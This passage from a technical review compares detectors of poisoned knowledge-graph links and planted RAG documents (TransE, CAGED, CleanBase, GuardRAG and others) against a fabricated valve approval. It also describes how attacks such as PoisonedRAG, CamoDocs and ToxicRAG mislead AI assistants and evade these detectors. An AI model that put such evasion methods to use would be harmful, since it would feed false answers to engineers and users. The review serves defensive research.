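where γ is a margin, say 1. For V30 the corrupted copy might be (Valve V30, approved for, Rotterdam), with a length of 4.72. The sum is 1 + 0.14 − 4.72 = −3.58, so the loss is 0 and this pair changes nothing. The model learns only from corrupted copies that come within the margin of the true link, and most random ones soon stop doing so. It therefore becomes good at telling oxygen from Rotterdam but gets less practice at telling oxygen from nitrogen.

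In *Contrastive Knowledge Graph Error Detection*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2022) make the same complaint about random replacement, which produces triples such as (Newton, nationality, Google), while real errors look more like (Bruce Lee, place of birth, China). The second triple is false because Lee was born in San Francisco's Chinatown, but everything in it is related.

TransE also does badly when people apply one cutoff to all links. Dong, Kertkeidkachorn and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Refining Noisy Knowledge Graph with Large Language Models* on two standard graphs, WN18RR (relations between words) and FB15K-237 (general facts from the old Freebase database). They corrupted 10% of the triples at random and accepted any triple with a length below 0.1. Of the triples TransE accepted, 89.6% were sound on WN18RR and 88.4% on FB15K-237. Since 90% of all triples were sound, accepting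 them at random would have worked just as well.

Part of the trouble may be that each relation has its own range of scores. Memariani, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Mind The Margins*, avoid this by comparing a stored tail only with other possible tails for the same head and relation. For V12, the program would score "approved for" with every entity in the graph and measure how far the score for "oxygen service" exceeds the 99th percentile of the scores for unrecorded tails. V12's false approval would have a large margin, but *Mind The Margins* warns against reading the margin as an indicator of truth, because it measures only how strongly the model supports the link.

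### Paths between two entities

TransE scores one link at a time. Path methods also check whether other links connect the same two entities. *A Survey of Task-Oriented Knowledge Graph Reasoning* (Niu, Li and Lin, 2025) gives the example of a man born in San Francisco, which is in California. Together, those two links are evidence about his nationality, though neither states it.

In the parts graph, V30 might link to cleaning procedure C7, and C7 to oxygen service. If "cleaned by" is the arrow (0.5, 0.7) and "prepares for" is (1.5, −1.2), they add up to (2.0, −0.5), the arrow for "approved for". The path through C7 therefore leads to the same place as the direct link, which supports the approval. V12 has no link to a cleaning procedure, so a path method might well assign its approval link a lower confidence. That would improve on TransE, which ranked the fabricated link above the true one.

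In rough terms, CKRL adds the paths between a link's head and tail entities to TransE, and KGTtm also uses the wider structure of the graph. Both detectors date from before 2022, and both beat plain TransE in Zhang and colleagues' tests.

A path may be missing only because a fact was never recorded in the graph. Shami, Marchesin and Silvello (2026) note in *Benchmarking Large Language Models for Knowledge Graph Validation* that incomplete graphs severely limit path methods, and that several of these methods count only supporting paths. In Zhao and colleagues' film example, such a method would find few paths supporting the false link (Manchester, cityOf, England), but it would not count the links placing Manchester in the United States as evidence against that link.

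Shami and colleagues go further and say that such methods can't assess a graph's accuracy at all, because they rely entirely on that graph. This seems too strong for stray errors, which a mostly sound graph can expose. But the objection is fair when there is an attacker, since someone who can add a false approval for V12 can probably also add a false link to C7.

### CAGED compares two views of a link

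CAGED, the detector that Zhang and colleagues built, checks whether a triple fits in with the other facts about its head and also with the other facts about its tail. It works like this:

1. The program turns every triple in the graph into a node.
2. It connects these nodes in two ways. In the first view, a triple's neighbours are the other triples that contain its head entity. In the second, they are the triples that contain its tail entity.
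3. A neural network computes an embedding of the triple in each view, x in the first and z in the second. It gives each neighbour a weight and ignores neighbours whose weight is very low, since those may be errors themselves.
4. Training pulls x and z together when they belong to the same triple and pushes them apart when they don't. It also reduces the TransE loss at the same time.

The confidence in a triple is

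C = σ(sim(x, z) − λE),

where sim is the similarity of the two embeddings, E is the TransE length, λ sets the balance between them and σ squeezes the result into the range from 0 to 1. With λ = 1, a similarity of 0.9 and V30's length of 0.14 give σ(0.76) ≈ 0.68. For V12 and Rotterdam, a similarity of 0.1 and a length of 4.91 give σ(−4.81) ≈ 0.008.

For the fabricated approval, the first view contains V12's alloy, seal material and size. The second contains all the other valves approved for oxygen, many of which have the same alloy and seals. The two views agree, so the link gets about the same confidence as V30's.

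Zhang and colleagues tested the detectors on three graphs in which 5% of the triples were wrong. The third, NELL-995, comes from facts that software extracted from the web. Each cell below gives precision among the 1% of triples with the lowest confidence, then among the lowest 5%.

| Detector | FB15K-237 | WN18RR | NELL-995 |
|---|---|---|---|
| TransE | 0.756 / 0.488 | 0.581 / 0.331 | 0.659 / 0.383 |
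| CKRL | 0.789 / 0.574 | 0.675 / 0.349 | 0.735 / 0.450 |
| KGTtm | 0.815 / 0.579 | 0.770 / 0.396 | 0.808 / 0.481 |
| CAGED | 0.852 / 0.595 | 0.826 / 0.469 | 0.850 / 0.516 |

When a detector flags exactly as many triples as there are errors, its precision equals its detection rate. The second figures are therefore also detection rates. CAGED found between 47% and 60% of the errors, which is a big improvement on TransE, but it still missed roughly half.

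Precision also depends on how common errors are. When Zhang and colleagues raised the share of errors in NELL-995 from 5% to 15%, CAGED's precision among the lowest-scoring 5% of links rose from 0.516 to 0.823.

### Random errors against similar ones

CCA, a detector published in early 2024, came out of a test of whether TransE and CAGED could handle more realistic errors. Its developers added 5% of false triples to FB15K-237 and WN18RR in two ways. One set of errors was random. The other was semantically similar, meaning that the false triples were close in meaning to true ones. Both detectors did well on the random errors and much worse on the similar ones. These are CAGED's results on FB15K-237:

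| Triples flagged | Precision, random errors | Precision, similar errors |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest 1% | 0.945 | 0.633 |
| Lowest 5% | 0.758 | 0.367 |

Among the lowest 5% of triples, precision again roughly equals the detection rate, so CAGED found about three-quarters of the random errors but only a little over a third of the similar ones. Flagging the same number of triples at random would have found about 5% of the errors, so CAGED did better than chance even on the similar ones.

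Zhang and colleagues had reported 0.852 and 0.595 for CAGED on a graph with the same number of entities, relations and triples. The lower figures may come from a different way of generating the errors. Readers can conclude little from an error detector's precision unless they know who made the errors and how.

The difference between 0.945 and 0.633 looks modest, but it becomes much larger at the base rate of the parts graph. In the test, CAGED flagged 1% of all triples. With similar errors, 0.633% of all triples were flagged errors, out of the 5% that were wrong, which gives a detection rate of 12.7%. The other 0.367% were sound, out of 95%, so the false positive rate was 0.39%. Suppose CAGED performed the same way on the parts graph, with its million links and 50 fabrications:

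| | If fabrications resemble random errors | If fabrications resemble similar errors |
|---|---|---|
| Detection rate | 18.9% | 12.7% |
| False positive rate | 0.058% | 0.39% |
| Fabricated links found | 9 | 6 |
| Sound links flagged | about 580 | about 3,860 |
| Precision | 1.6% | 0.16% |
| Review time at five minutes a flag | 49 hours | 322 hours |

Precision falls to a tenth, compared with two-thirds in the test. A reviewer would find six fabricated links in about two months of work, leaving 44 in the graph.

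According to the CCA paper, existing detectors struggled because they relied mainly on the graph's structure and ignored its text. CCA computes one representation of a triple from the wording of its entities and relation, and another from the links around it. Training makes the two agree for ordinary triples. The detector then combines them to estimate its confidence in the triple, which should be lower where text and structure disagree.

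This could help with V12. If its catalogue description reads "for air and nitrogen only", the text conflicts with the oxygen approval even though the surrounding links look normal. In a GraphRAG index, though, the description may come from the same documents as the links, so an attacker who plants a fake supplier bulletin can change both to agree. The description would also be of little help to CCA if it gave only V12's size and price.

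All these results date from 2024 or earlier, and newer detectors have done better on similar errors.

### Detectors built on language models

A language model can read a triple as a sentence and judge whether it sounds right, which should help detect errors that fit the graph's structure. Li, Huang and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Harnessing Diverse Perspectives* by corrupting about 30% of the triples in two graphs. They replaced entities and relations with others that had similar embeddings, which produced errors much like CCA's "similar" errors.

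Their own detector, MAKGED, uses four copies of the model Llama 2. One receives the links that lead out of the head entity, another receives the links that lead into it, and the other two receive the corresponding links for the tail entity. Each copy first judges the triple separately. If they disagree, they exchange arguments for up to three rounds and then vote. Another model breaks ties.

| Detector | Accuracy on FB15K | Accuracy on WN18RR |
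|---|---|---|
| CAGED | 60.9% | 65.4% |
| CCA | 74.6% | 76.2% |
| Llama 3 | 75.6% | 76.5% |
| KG-BERT, an older language-model detector | 76.8% | 81.6% |
| MAKGED | 77.5% | 82.8% |

Accuracy is the share of all triples that the detector classifies correctly. If 30% of the triples are wrong, a program that labels every triple as correct has 70% accuracy. CAGED scored below this baseline. The others scored above it, though on FB15K the best of them did so by less than eight points.

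Li and colleagues claim a gain of 6.62 percentage points on WN18RR over the best earlier methods, but that is the gain over CCA. KG-BERT scores higher than CCA in their own results, and the gain over KG-BERT is only 1.2 points. Some of their other figures are inconsistent. For example, the F1 scores reported for two language models on WN18RR are higher than both precision and detection rate, which is impossible because F1 is an average of the two. The accuracy figures are safer to use, but they can't be compared with CAGED's precision in the lowest 1% or 5%.

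The graph seems to help the language models. When Li and colleagues let the models discuss triples without information about the surrounding links, accuracy fell to 70.2% on FB15K and 68.0% on WN18RR. When the models had the links but no discussion, accuracy was 73.0% and 71.0%.

MAKGED also had the advantage of learning from thousands of labelled errors generated in the same way as the errors in the test. The parts company has no such list of fabricated links, and an attacker could generate them differently.

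Another option is to ask a language model about each link directly, without training it for the task. *OMNIA* (2026) describes prompts that contain only the triple, and others that add triples sharing its head, relation or tail. Dong and colleagues give Llama 3 the single most similar triple in the graph as context and ask for a yes or no. For V12's false approval, the most similar triple might be (Valve V30, approved for, oxygen service), which is true but provides no information about V12. It could easily make the model more inclined to answer yes. Dong and colleagues tested their method on random replacements, so their results wouldn't show whether this happens.

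Shami and colleagues provide the most useful evidence on how far to trust such answers. They asked commercial models and smaller open ones to judge 13,530 facts from three real datasets, in some tests using only what the models had learned in training. They concluded that none of the models was stable or reliable enough for checking real knowledge graphs. Letting several models vote didn't consistently beat using one. Adding outside evidence didn't consistently help either, although that is a different kind of check.

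The facts came from public graphs such as DBpedia and ranged from everyday knowledge to specialised subjects. A newer model would probably have learned more of them, but it would still have no information about V12. For a private part, the model can judge only whether the approval sounds plausible.

This also limits what a panel of models can add. *BLADE* (2026) required three language-model judges to agree, with a confidence of at least 0.80, and to cite the evidence supplied. It still cautions that the panel is not independent ground truth, because every system in the comparison responds to semantic plausibility. If three models all find V12's approval plausible, their agreement is therefore closer to a single opinion than to three independent ones.

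Language-model scores may be more useful for guiding human checks. In *LLMs as Stratification Signals for KG Accuracy Evaluation*, Marchesin, Ceccarello and Silvello use models' combined answers to sort a graph's links into groups, from which people then check samples, instead of relying on the models to estimate the graph's accuracy directly. A link the models misjudge goes into the wrong group, but a person can still find it.

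### Why random errors flatter a detector

Most tests inject errors because labelled real errors are scarce. Random replacement is the easiest method, but it mostly produces triples that a type rule would catch anyway.

Suppose the parts graph has 200,000 entities, of which 40 are services. A tester takes 10,000 genuine approvals and replaces the tail of each with a random entity. On average, only two will still point to a service. The rest will point to entities of the wrong type, such as cities, suppliers, steel grades or other valves. A detector that only checked entity types would find about 9,998 of the 10,000 errors, or 99.98%, but would still miss the oxygen approval for V12.

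Random errors also match the way these models are trained. TransE learns to distinguish stored triples from randomly corrupted ones, so a test with random errors repeats its training task. Zhang and colleagues criticise earlier detectors for this, but CAGED still uses random replacements for the TransE part of its training. When they trained it with that part alone, it found 38.3% of the errors in NELL-995, compared with 51.6% when they added the comparison of views.

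Similar errors are a better test, but they probably still make a detector look better than it would against a real attacker, for three reasons. First, a program that generates errors changes facts all over the graph, including places where the surrounding links expose the change, while an attacker picks one fact that matters and chooses a valve for which the lie is plausible. Second, the program usually changes one triple and leaves its surroundings alone, while an attacker can add a cleaning procedure, a certificate and a compatible lubricant to support the false approval. Third, an attacker who can get a similar scoring model can try several lies and plant the one with the highest confidence, perhaps using the link-prediction methods normally used to fill gaps in a graph.

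A company can test its detector on errors that are harder to spot than random replacements. Engineers could write 100 false approvals that they think a colleague would accept, add them to a copy of the graph and count how many the detector ranks near the bottom. The sample is small and the engineers aren't attackers, but the result would be more informative than a score on FB15K-237. A few of the false approvals should have supporting links, because path methods and CAGED are most likely to miss those.

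### When the detector learns the poison

These detectors usually train on the graph they are meant to check. TransE, for example, is trained to shorten every link in the graph, including the fabricated ones.

In the earlier example, V12 was at (1.1, 1.8). Suppose that training without the false approval would have put it at (1.6, 1.0). Following "approved for" from there leads to (3.6, 0.5), which misses "oxygen service" by 1.03. That is seven times V30's length of 0.14 and might have put the link near the top of a reviewer's list. But training on the false approval as if it were true moves V12 until the length is only 0.10.

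Zhang and colleagues saw a similar effect with ordinary errors. When they replaced CAGED's network with a standard one that treats every stored triple as correct, the detection rate on NELL-995 dropped from 51.6% to 41.4%. They think the standard network fits the false triples and then fails to detect them. CAGED reduces the problem by ignoring neighbours with low weights, on the assumption that false triples are mostly unrelated to the triples around them. That assumption holds less well for (Bill Gates, CEO, Google) than for the triple linking Newton and Google, and it hardly holds at all for V12's oxygen approval.

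An attacker can also poison the training data without changing the link being scored. Memariani and colleagues cite earlier work in which adding or deleting a few facts changed the plausibility of a chosen triple. If someone plants false oxygen approvals for ten valves similar to V12, those approvals all help train the model to link valves of this type to oxygen lines. If a reviewer then removed V12's approval but left the other ten, the model would still score V12's approval as plausible.

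One remedy is to train the detector on an old snapshot that people have reason to trust and use it to score only the links added since, so that the new links can't influence their own scores. This works poorly for new parts, because an entity that wasn't in the old snapshot has no embedding, and a company has the fewest other records to compare for newly listed parts. *Enhancing Large Language Models with Reliable Knowledge Graphs* (Zhang, 2025) extends CAGED with entity attributes for cases where important links are missing. A new valve's alloy and size could help a detector score its links, provided the attacker didn't supply those too.

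If no trusted snapshot exists, the company can divide the links into ten groups, train on nine and score the tenth, then repeat until every link has been scored by a model that wasn't trained on it. In the example, removing V12's approval from training would bring its length back towards 1.03. But the ten valves with planted approvals would be spread over the groups, so about nine of them would still be in the training data each time.

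## Finding groups of suspiciously similar documents

An attacker who plants ten similar false approvals can mislead a link scorer, but the repetition can also expose the attack. Many attackers plant several texts to push one false answer, and those texts tend to resemble each other more than ordinary documents do.

Detectors that look for groups of suspiciously similar documents can check an ordinary RAG store or the source folder from which a GraphRAG system builds its graph. They can't find a link that someone typed straight into the graph, because they examine only documents. Looking for similar links wouldn't work well either, because all the genuine oxygen approvals in the parts graph have nearly the same wording.

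### Why planted texts look alike

The standard example is PoisonedRAG, an attack that Zou, Geng and colleagues published in 2025. A planted text works only if the retriever picks it for the target question and the language model adopts its answer, so PoisonedRAG gives each text one part for each purpose. In the black-box version, where the attacker knows nothing about the retriever, the first part is the question itself. In the white-box version, the attacker knows the retriever and tunes the first part to match the question's embedding.

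A single planted text has to compete with sound documents, but several can displace them. In *CleanBase*, Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026) planted five texts for each target question in a system that retrieved five documents at a time. On Natural Questions, a dataset built from Wikipedia, planted texts made up 98% of the documents retrieved under the black-box attack, and the system gave the attacker's answer to 88% of the target questions. On a smaller finance dataset, planting two texts instead of five lowered the success rate from 42% to 29%.

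The five texts discuss the same question and assert the same answer, so their embeddings end up close together. In *GuardRAG*, Jiao, Wei and colleagues (2026) measured this for three attacks on three datasets, with 100 questions for each combination. In 896 of the 900 cases, the planted texts were closer on average to each other than to the sound documents retrieved with them. White-box texts were less alike than black-box ones. On Natural Questions, the average distance between two planted texts was 0.38 for black-box PoisonedRAG and 0.52 for the white-box version, compared with 0.68 between two sound documents.

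The text planted by the black-box version of PoisonedRAG is even simpler to spot because it contains the question. *CamoDocs* (Jung, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) tested a filter that drops any retrieved document containing a near-copy of the user's question, and PoisonedRAG's success rate stayed below 12% in every test. An attacker can get past that filter by paraphrasing the question, but the planted texts still resemble each other in meaning.

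### How CleanBase works

CleanBase, the detector that Jin and colleagues built, searches the whole store before anyone asks a question:

1. A program computes an embedding for every document and links each document to the k = 10 others most similar to it. It uses cosine similarity, which is 1 when two embeddings point in the same direction and falls as they diverge.
2. The program takes a random half of these links and computes the mean μ and standard deviation σ of their similarities. It then removes every link that doesn't exceed the threshold τ = μ + zσ, with z = 2.5.
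3. In what remains, it flags all the documents in any clique of three or more, where each has a link to every other.

Without the second step, CleanBase flagged 99.5% of the legitimate documents in Natural Questions, because almost every document has two neighbours that are also neighbours of each other.

Suppose an attacker puts three fake supplier bulletins in the parts company's document store, each claiming that Valve V12 has approval for oxygen service. The store also holds V12's genuine data sheet and a genuine procedure for cleaning oxygen equipment. To keep the example short, suppose that all five are among each other's ten nearest neighbours, so step 1 links all ten pairs. Across the whole store μ is 0.70 and σ is 0.06, which gives

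τ = 0.70 + 2.5 × 0.06 = 0.85.

These are the similarities, with the links that survive step 2 in bold:

| | Bulletin 2 | Bulletin 3 | Data sheet | Cleaning procedure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bulletin 1 | **0.93** | **0.90** | 0.82 | 0.66 |
| Bulletin 2 | | **0.91** | 0.80 | 0.68 |
| Bulletin 3 | | | **0.86** | 0.64 |
| Data sheet | | | | 0.60 |

The three bulletins form a clique, so CleanBase flags them. The data sheet keeps only its link to Bulletin 3 and passes.

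Small changes in similarity would alter this result. If the similarity between the data sheet and Bulletin 1 were 0.86 instead of 0.82, the data sheet would form a clique with Bulletins 1 and 3, and CleanBase would flag the genuine data sheet too. If the attacker reworded Bulletin 3 until its similarity to Bulletin 1 fell to 0.84, no clique would remain and CleanBase would flag none of the three bulletins.

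### What the error bounds assume

Jin and colleagues also derive upper limits on CleanBase's false positive and miss rates. Both limits depend on p, the probability that two documents which aren't planted for the same target have a similarity above τ. CleanBase flags a sound document when two of its neighbours also have a link to each other. Ten neighbours make 45 pairs, so the first part of the false positive limit is

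1 − (1 − p)^45.

Further terms allow for planted neighbours and for documents with a full set of ten neighbours. According to the paper, p would be below 0.01 if similarities followed a bell curve. At 0.01, the first part alone is 36%, and with 500 planted texts the full limit is far above 100%, so it guarantees nothing. For a store the size of Natural Questions, p has to be around one in a million for the limit to drop to about 1%. Such a small p is possible, since τ comes from documents that are already nearest neighbours, while p refers to pairs drawn from the whole store.

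The limit on misses depends on the chance that all three links between three planted texts survive. If each link has a 90% chance of surviving, all three survive with probability 0.9³, or about 73%, so the limit can't be lower than 27%. With five planted texts, each one belongs to six possible triangles, so the real miss rate is usually lower than the limit.

The derivation makes three assumptions:

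- The attacker plants at least three texts for each target.
- Two documents get a link only if each is among the other's ten nearest. The version that Jin and colleagues normally run is looser and needs only one of the two.
- The similarities of different pairs are independent.

The formula's least realistic assumption is independence. Two data sheets that closely resemble a third usually resemble each other, so clean documents form cliques more often than the formula predicts. The measured error rates are therefore a better guide than the formula.

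### Results on six datasets

Jin and colleagues tested CleanBase on six datasets against nine attacks, with an average false positive rate below 2%. Five of the attacks plant explicit instructions to the model, and CleanBase missed 2% or less of those texts on average. It did worse against some of the attacks designed for RAG. These are the results for PoisonedRAG, with false positives from the black-box tests:

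| Dataset | Documents | Sound documents flagged | Black-box texts missed | White-box texts missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 2,681,468 | 1.8% (about 48,000) | 9.6% | 72.6% |
| HotpotQA | 5,233,329 | 4.0% (about 209,000) | 1.0% | 23.8% |
| FEVER | 5,416,568 | 3.4% (about 184,000) | 13.0% | 66.0% |
| FiQA | 57,638 | 0.8% (about 460) | 4.4% | 38.2% |
| ArguAna | 8,674 | 1.1% (about 95) | 6.0% | 0.2% |
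| SciFact | 5,183 | 0.1% (about 5) | 0.0% | 4.4% |
| Average | | 1.9% | 5.7% | 34.2% |

The white-box texts are harder to find because the attacker tunes each one to the question separately, without keeping them similar to each other.

CleanBase did much better than two detectors that check each document separately for injected instructions. Meta's PromptGuard wrongly flagged 27.9% of clean documents. DataSentinel wrongly flagged only 0.4% of them, but it missed 98.4% of the black-box PoisonedRAG texts, which contain false statements rather than instructions to the model.

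Deleting everything CleanBase flagged also made the attacks less successful. On HotpotQA, black-box PoisonedRAG's success rate fell from 97% to 6%, and the white-box version's fell from 94% to 28%. On Natural Questions, the white-box attack still succeeded 73% of the time, down from 91%.

The average false positive rate gives each dataset equal weight, though the three largest have far more documents and two of them have the highest rates. Across all 13.4 million documents, the rate is about 3.3%. Even at the 1.8% rate for Natural Questions, the list includes about 48,000 sound documents and roughly 450 of the 500 planted ones, so its precision is 0.9%. Reading them at five minutes each would take more than 4,000 hours. A reviewer could save time by judging a whole clique at once, which would cut the number of decisions to a third or less if the cliques didn't overlap.

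Jin and colleagues delete the flagged documents without review. They argue that this does little harm because other documents repeat the same information. To test this, they wrote questions about documents that CleanBase, PromptGuard or DataSentinel had wrongly flagged. The retriever found the source document for 93.8% of these questions before cleaning and 85.0% after CleanBase's deletions. The answer score fell only slightly, from 83.4 to 82.8.

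That score isn't very reassuring because it measures how similar the answer's embedding is to that of a reference answer, which is a lenient test. PromptGuard deleted so many documents that the retriever found only 10.3% of the sources, yet the score was still 73.8. Facts are also repeated far more often in Wikipedia than in a parts store. V12's data sheet may be the only document that gives its pressure class, so the answer could be lost if CleanBase deletes it.

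Product documents may also cause problems because manufacturers write them from templates. In a store with many kinds of documents, the data sheets for a family of nearly identical valves would have unusually high similarities and could form a clique. In a store made up almost entirely of such sheets, CleanBase could instead fail to flag any documents, including those an attacker planted. For example, if μ were 0.92 and σ were 0.04, the threshold would be 1.02, and no link would survive because cosine similarity can't exceed 1.

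How many poisoned texts CleanBase misses also depends heavily on the embedding model. On Natural Questions, it missed 9.6% of the black-box texts with the default model, 41.6% with Contriever, and 92.6% with ANCE. The false positive rates were all below 3%, so a company that looked only at how many documents CleanBase flagged wouldn't notice the difference. Planting test documents in a copy of the store, as with a link scorer, would reveal it.

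### When the attacker knows about CleanBase

An attacker who knows that a detector looks for similar texts can make them less similar. Jin and colleagues tested this in two ways. In the black-box test, the attacker knew the method but not its settings and had a language model rewrite the five texts to be as different as possible. In the white-box test, the attacker also knew the embedding model and tuned the texts to stay close to the question but far from each other. These are averages over the six datasets:

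| Adapted attack | Texts missed before adapting | Texts missed after adapting | Success without CleanBase | Success with CleanBase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black-box | 5.7% | 20.3% | 46.8% | 20.0% |
| White-box | 34.2% | 96.1% | 38.7% | 37.3% |

CleanBase still cut the success rate of the rewritten texts by more than half. It was almost useless against the white-box attacker, whose attack on HotpotQA succeeded 77% of the time with or without it.

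Jin and colleagues point out that evading detection makes the attack less effective. Even with no defence in place, the white-box attack's success rate fell from 48.8% to 38.7% after the attacker adapted it. But an attacker who wants one false oxygen approval to reach one engineer may accept those odds. Jin and colleagues also acknowledge that CleanBase offers no provable guarantee and that stronger adaptive attacks may exist.

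An attacker can evade CleanBase even more simply by planting fewer texts. Two texts can't form a clique by themselves, and in the tests on FiQA, CleanBase didn't reduce the success of attacks that used one or two texts per question. It might still flag a planted text that happened to form a clique with genuine documents, but it would then flag those documents too.

### Clustering only the retrieved documents

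TrustRAG, which Zhou and colleagues published in 2025, looks for similar texts only among the documents the retriever fetches for a question. It groups them into clusters and discards any that are suspiciously tight. The language model then removes information that conflicts with what it learned in training. The search covers a handful of documents instead of millions, and a false alarm affects only one answer and doesn't permanently delete anything. However, the process must be repeated for every question. In Jin and colleagues' tests, an answer took 19.9 seconds with TrustRAG and 8.4 without.

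TrustRAG held the average success rate of white-box PoisonedRAG attacks to 10.7%, compared with 29.5% for CleanBase. But TrustRAG also discarded many useful documents. On the questions about wrongly flagged documents, the share of source documents that reached the model fell from 93.8% to 64.1%.

Jung and colleagues found much greater harm on NeoQA, a dataset about fictional events that a model can't know from training. With no attack, TrustRAG removed 91% of the retrieved documents, and the share of correct answers fell from 29.1% to 5.8%. Changing the clustering threshold didn't raise that share above 12.6%. On HotpotQA, where the model could answer 37.2% of the questions without any documents, the share fell only from 49.1% to 43.7%. A private catalogue of parts is more like NeoQA, because a model would need the documents to answer questions about it.

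GuardRAG does its filtering without the language model:

1. It retrieves ten documents instead of the usual five and removes near-duplicates, meaning pairs with a cosine similarity of at least 0.98.
2. For each remaining document, it measures the distance to the nearest other document. It sorts these distances, finds the largest gap between consecutive values and uses the midpoint of that gap as the clustering threshold. If the midpoint is above 0.702, it doesn't cluster the documents at all.
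3. It gives every cluster of three or more documents a suspicion score and removes the cluster with the highest one.

The score is

S = r · log(n + 1) / (s + ε),

where r is the similarity between the question and the centre of the cluster, n is the number of documents in it, s is their average distance from the centre and ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero. Large, tight clusters that closely match the question get the highest scores.

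In tests by Jiao and colleagues, GuardRAG reduced black-box PoisonedRAG's average success rate to between 0.8% and 8.0% on three datasets, while removing 3% to 10% of the sound documents. The white-box version succeeded between 5.7% and 16.2% of the time. They also tried two attacks designed to evade GuardRAG. Splitting the five texts into a group of three and a group of two hardly helped the attacker, who succeeded 6% of the time. An attacker who used GuardRAG's output to choose the texts succeeded 23% of the time, compared with 77% against an undefended system. Each result comes from about 100 questions per dataset. The paper doesn't compare GuardRAG with TrustRAG, so it isn't clear which works better.

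GuardRAG has no separate step to decide whether the top-scoring cluster is poisoned. If any cluster has three documents, it removes one cluster, even when nobody has attacked the system. This did little damage on ordinary questions, where accuracy was 90%. But when Jiao and colleagues added several correct passages that paraphrased each other, GuardRAG removed an average of 3.6 passages per question and accuracy fell to 72%.

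GuardRAG can remove sound passages along with planted ones. In one case, the question was which county Macungie, Pennsylvania, belongs to. Of the ten passages, five planted ones gave Montgomery County, four sound ones gave Lehigh County, and the last was a page of flats to rent. The largest gap in the distances ran from 0.572 to 0.822, so the threshold was the midpoint, 0.697, just under the cap. At that threshold, the planted and sound passages merged into one cluster, and GuardRAG removed all nine. The model still answered "Lehigh County", presumably from memory, since the rental page didn't contain the answer.

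The same thing could easily happen with V12. A fake bulletin and a genuine data sheet discuss the same valve in the same vocabulary, and may differ mainly in one word about oxygen. If GuardRAG removed both, the assistant would have no evidence either way. The result could be worse if the attacker planted only one bulletin and the store held three editions of the genuine data sheet. The three editions would form the tight, relevant cluster, so GuardRAG might remove them and leave the bulletin.

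### Attacks that leave no cluster

Newer attacks avoid the pattern these detectors rely on. Jung and colleagues' CamoDocs attack still plants many texts, ten per question in their tests. But the texts don't repeat the question, and they mix false claims with ordinary content so that their embeddings spread out among those of sound documents. On HotpotQA with Llama 3.1, CamoDocs succeeded 29.1% of the time against TrustRAG, compared with 8.2% for PoisonedRAG. Newer commercial models were also vulnerable. With GPT-5.4-mini, CamoDocs succeeded 61.8% of the time on average across seven defences. CleanBase wasn't one of the seven, but its poor results against texts tuned to be dissimilar suggest that it would miss many of these too.

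*ToxicRAG* (Lu, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack that needs only one planted document per question, so it leaves no group to find. The document presents the false answer as an update by acknowledging the old answer, explaining why it no longer holds and naming authorities that supposedly agree. The attack succeeded 61% to 91% of the time across three datasets and four models.

These figures come from very small collections. For Natural Questions, Lu and colleagues searched 115 to 127 sound passages instead of the full 2.68 million, so the planted text had little competition. They also tested no defences. The results are therefore weak evidence about an attack on all of Wikipedia. They may be more relevant to a private store, where only one or two sound documents may answer a question about one valve. A single bulletin announcing that V12's oxygen approval "has now been extended"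 would look like many genuine supplier notices, and neither CleanBase nor GuardRAG would have a group of planted texts to find.

### Filters for odd wording

A filter that examines each text by itself doesn't need a group. The usual choice is perplexity, a measure of how unexpected a text is to a language model. For a text of N tokens,

perplexity = exp(−(1/N) Σ log pₙ),

where pₙ is the probability that the model gave to the nth token after reading the ones before it. If every token had a probability of 1/20, the perplexity would be 20. Garbled text scores high because each word is hard to predict, while text that a language model wrote may score unusually low.

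Alizadeh Noughabi, Zarrinkalam and Dehghantanha (2026), in *Defense Against Knowledge Poisoning Attack on GraphRAG*, tested a perplexity filter on planted text written by GPT-5-mini, using an older OpenAI model to compute the perplexity. The filter's AUC was 0.54 on MuSiQue and 0.64 on HotpotQA, two sets of questions that require more than one fact to answer. They then proposed their own method, which checks the retrieved graph one reasoning step at a time.

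The area under the curve (AUC) is the probability that the filter ranks a randomly chosen poisoned passage as more suspicious than a randomly chosen clean one. Suppose two poisoned passages have suspicion scores of 40 and 25, and three clean ones have 30, 20 and 10. The poisoned passage scores higher in five of the six poisoned-clean pairs, so the AUC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Perfect separation gives 1 and guessing gives 0.5, so the filter's AUC of 0.54 on MuSiQue was barely better than guessing.

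Even a much higher AUC wouldn't prove that a filter was usable on a large knowledge base. AUC averages over every possible cutoff, but when only a tiny fraction of documents are poisoned, the cutoff must be strict enough that the filter flags almost no clean ones.

Perplexity filters may do better against CamoDocs, because its word substitutions make parts of the text read strangely, but they are poorly suited to detecting fluent fakes. If an attacker took a genuine bulletin that approves V12 for nitrogen and changed "nitrogen" to "oxygen", the two bulletins would have almost the same perplexity.

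## Detecting poisoned evidence while a question is answered

A planted text that reads normally and belongs to no cluster may go unnoticed until the assistant gives a wrong answer. Some detectors, like TrustRAG and GuardRAG, therefore run when a question is asked and check only the texts retrieved for it. Because there is so little to check, the system can make several model calls.

Some poison also causes no conflict until a question uses it. In Zhao and colleagues' film example, the link (Manchester, cityOf, England) would be true of the English Manchester, and a reviewer who saw it alone might well accept it. It causes an error only when a question connects it to a film shot in Massachusetts.

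### One false relation, several wrong answers

GRAGPoison, Liang and colleagues' graph attack, exploits the way different questions often depend on the same relation. For example, questions about how to detect and how to mitigate the Stuxnet malware both depend on which technique it uses, so one false statement about the technique can spoil both answers. The attack adds a false relation that competes with the true one, along with supporting relations that make the false one look well connected. In the main tests, each poisoned relation affected between 2.3 and 3.4 questions on average, depending on the dataset.

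The attack had no measurable effect on other questions. An administrator who tested the assistant with randomly chosen questions could therefore see it answer all of them correctly even though the graph was poisoned.

Liang and colleagues then tried several defences:

- **Rewording the question.** This lowered the attack's success rate by at most 2.9 percentage points, because every wording leads to the same entities in the graph.
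- **Letting the model use its own knowledge.** This lowered the success rate by 0.9 to 5.8 points.
- **Comparing the reasoning in three answers to the same question.** This stopped roughly 10% of attacks on geographical and medical questions but didn't help on cybersecurity. If all three answers rest on the same false relation, they will probably agree.
- **Giving each source a trust score.** This was the most effective defence, cutting the success rate on a general-knowledge dataset from 89.2% to 45.7%.

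The test unfairly favored the trust scores because the researchers knew which text was planted and gave it 3 out of 5, while giving clean text 5. A company would have to work out the scores from provenance, and might well give a 5 to a bulletin uploaded from a stolen staff account.

### HoG-GRAG checks each step

HoG-GRAG (Hop-wise Guard for GraphRAG) is the step-by-step method that Alizadeh Noughabi and colleagues proposed after their perplexity filter did badly. It is for questions that need several facts in a row, where each fact is one "hop". It works like this:

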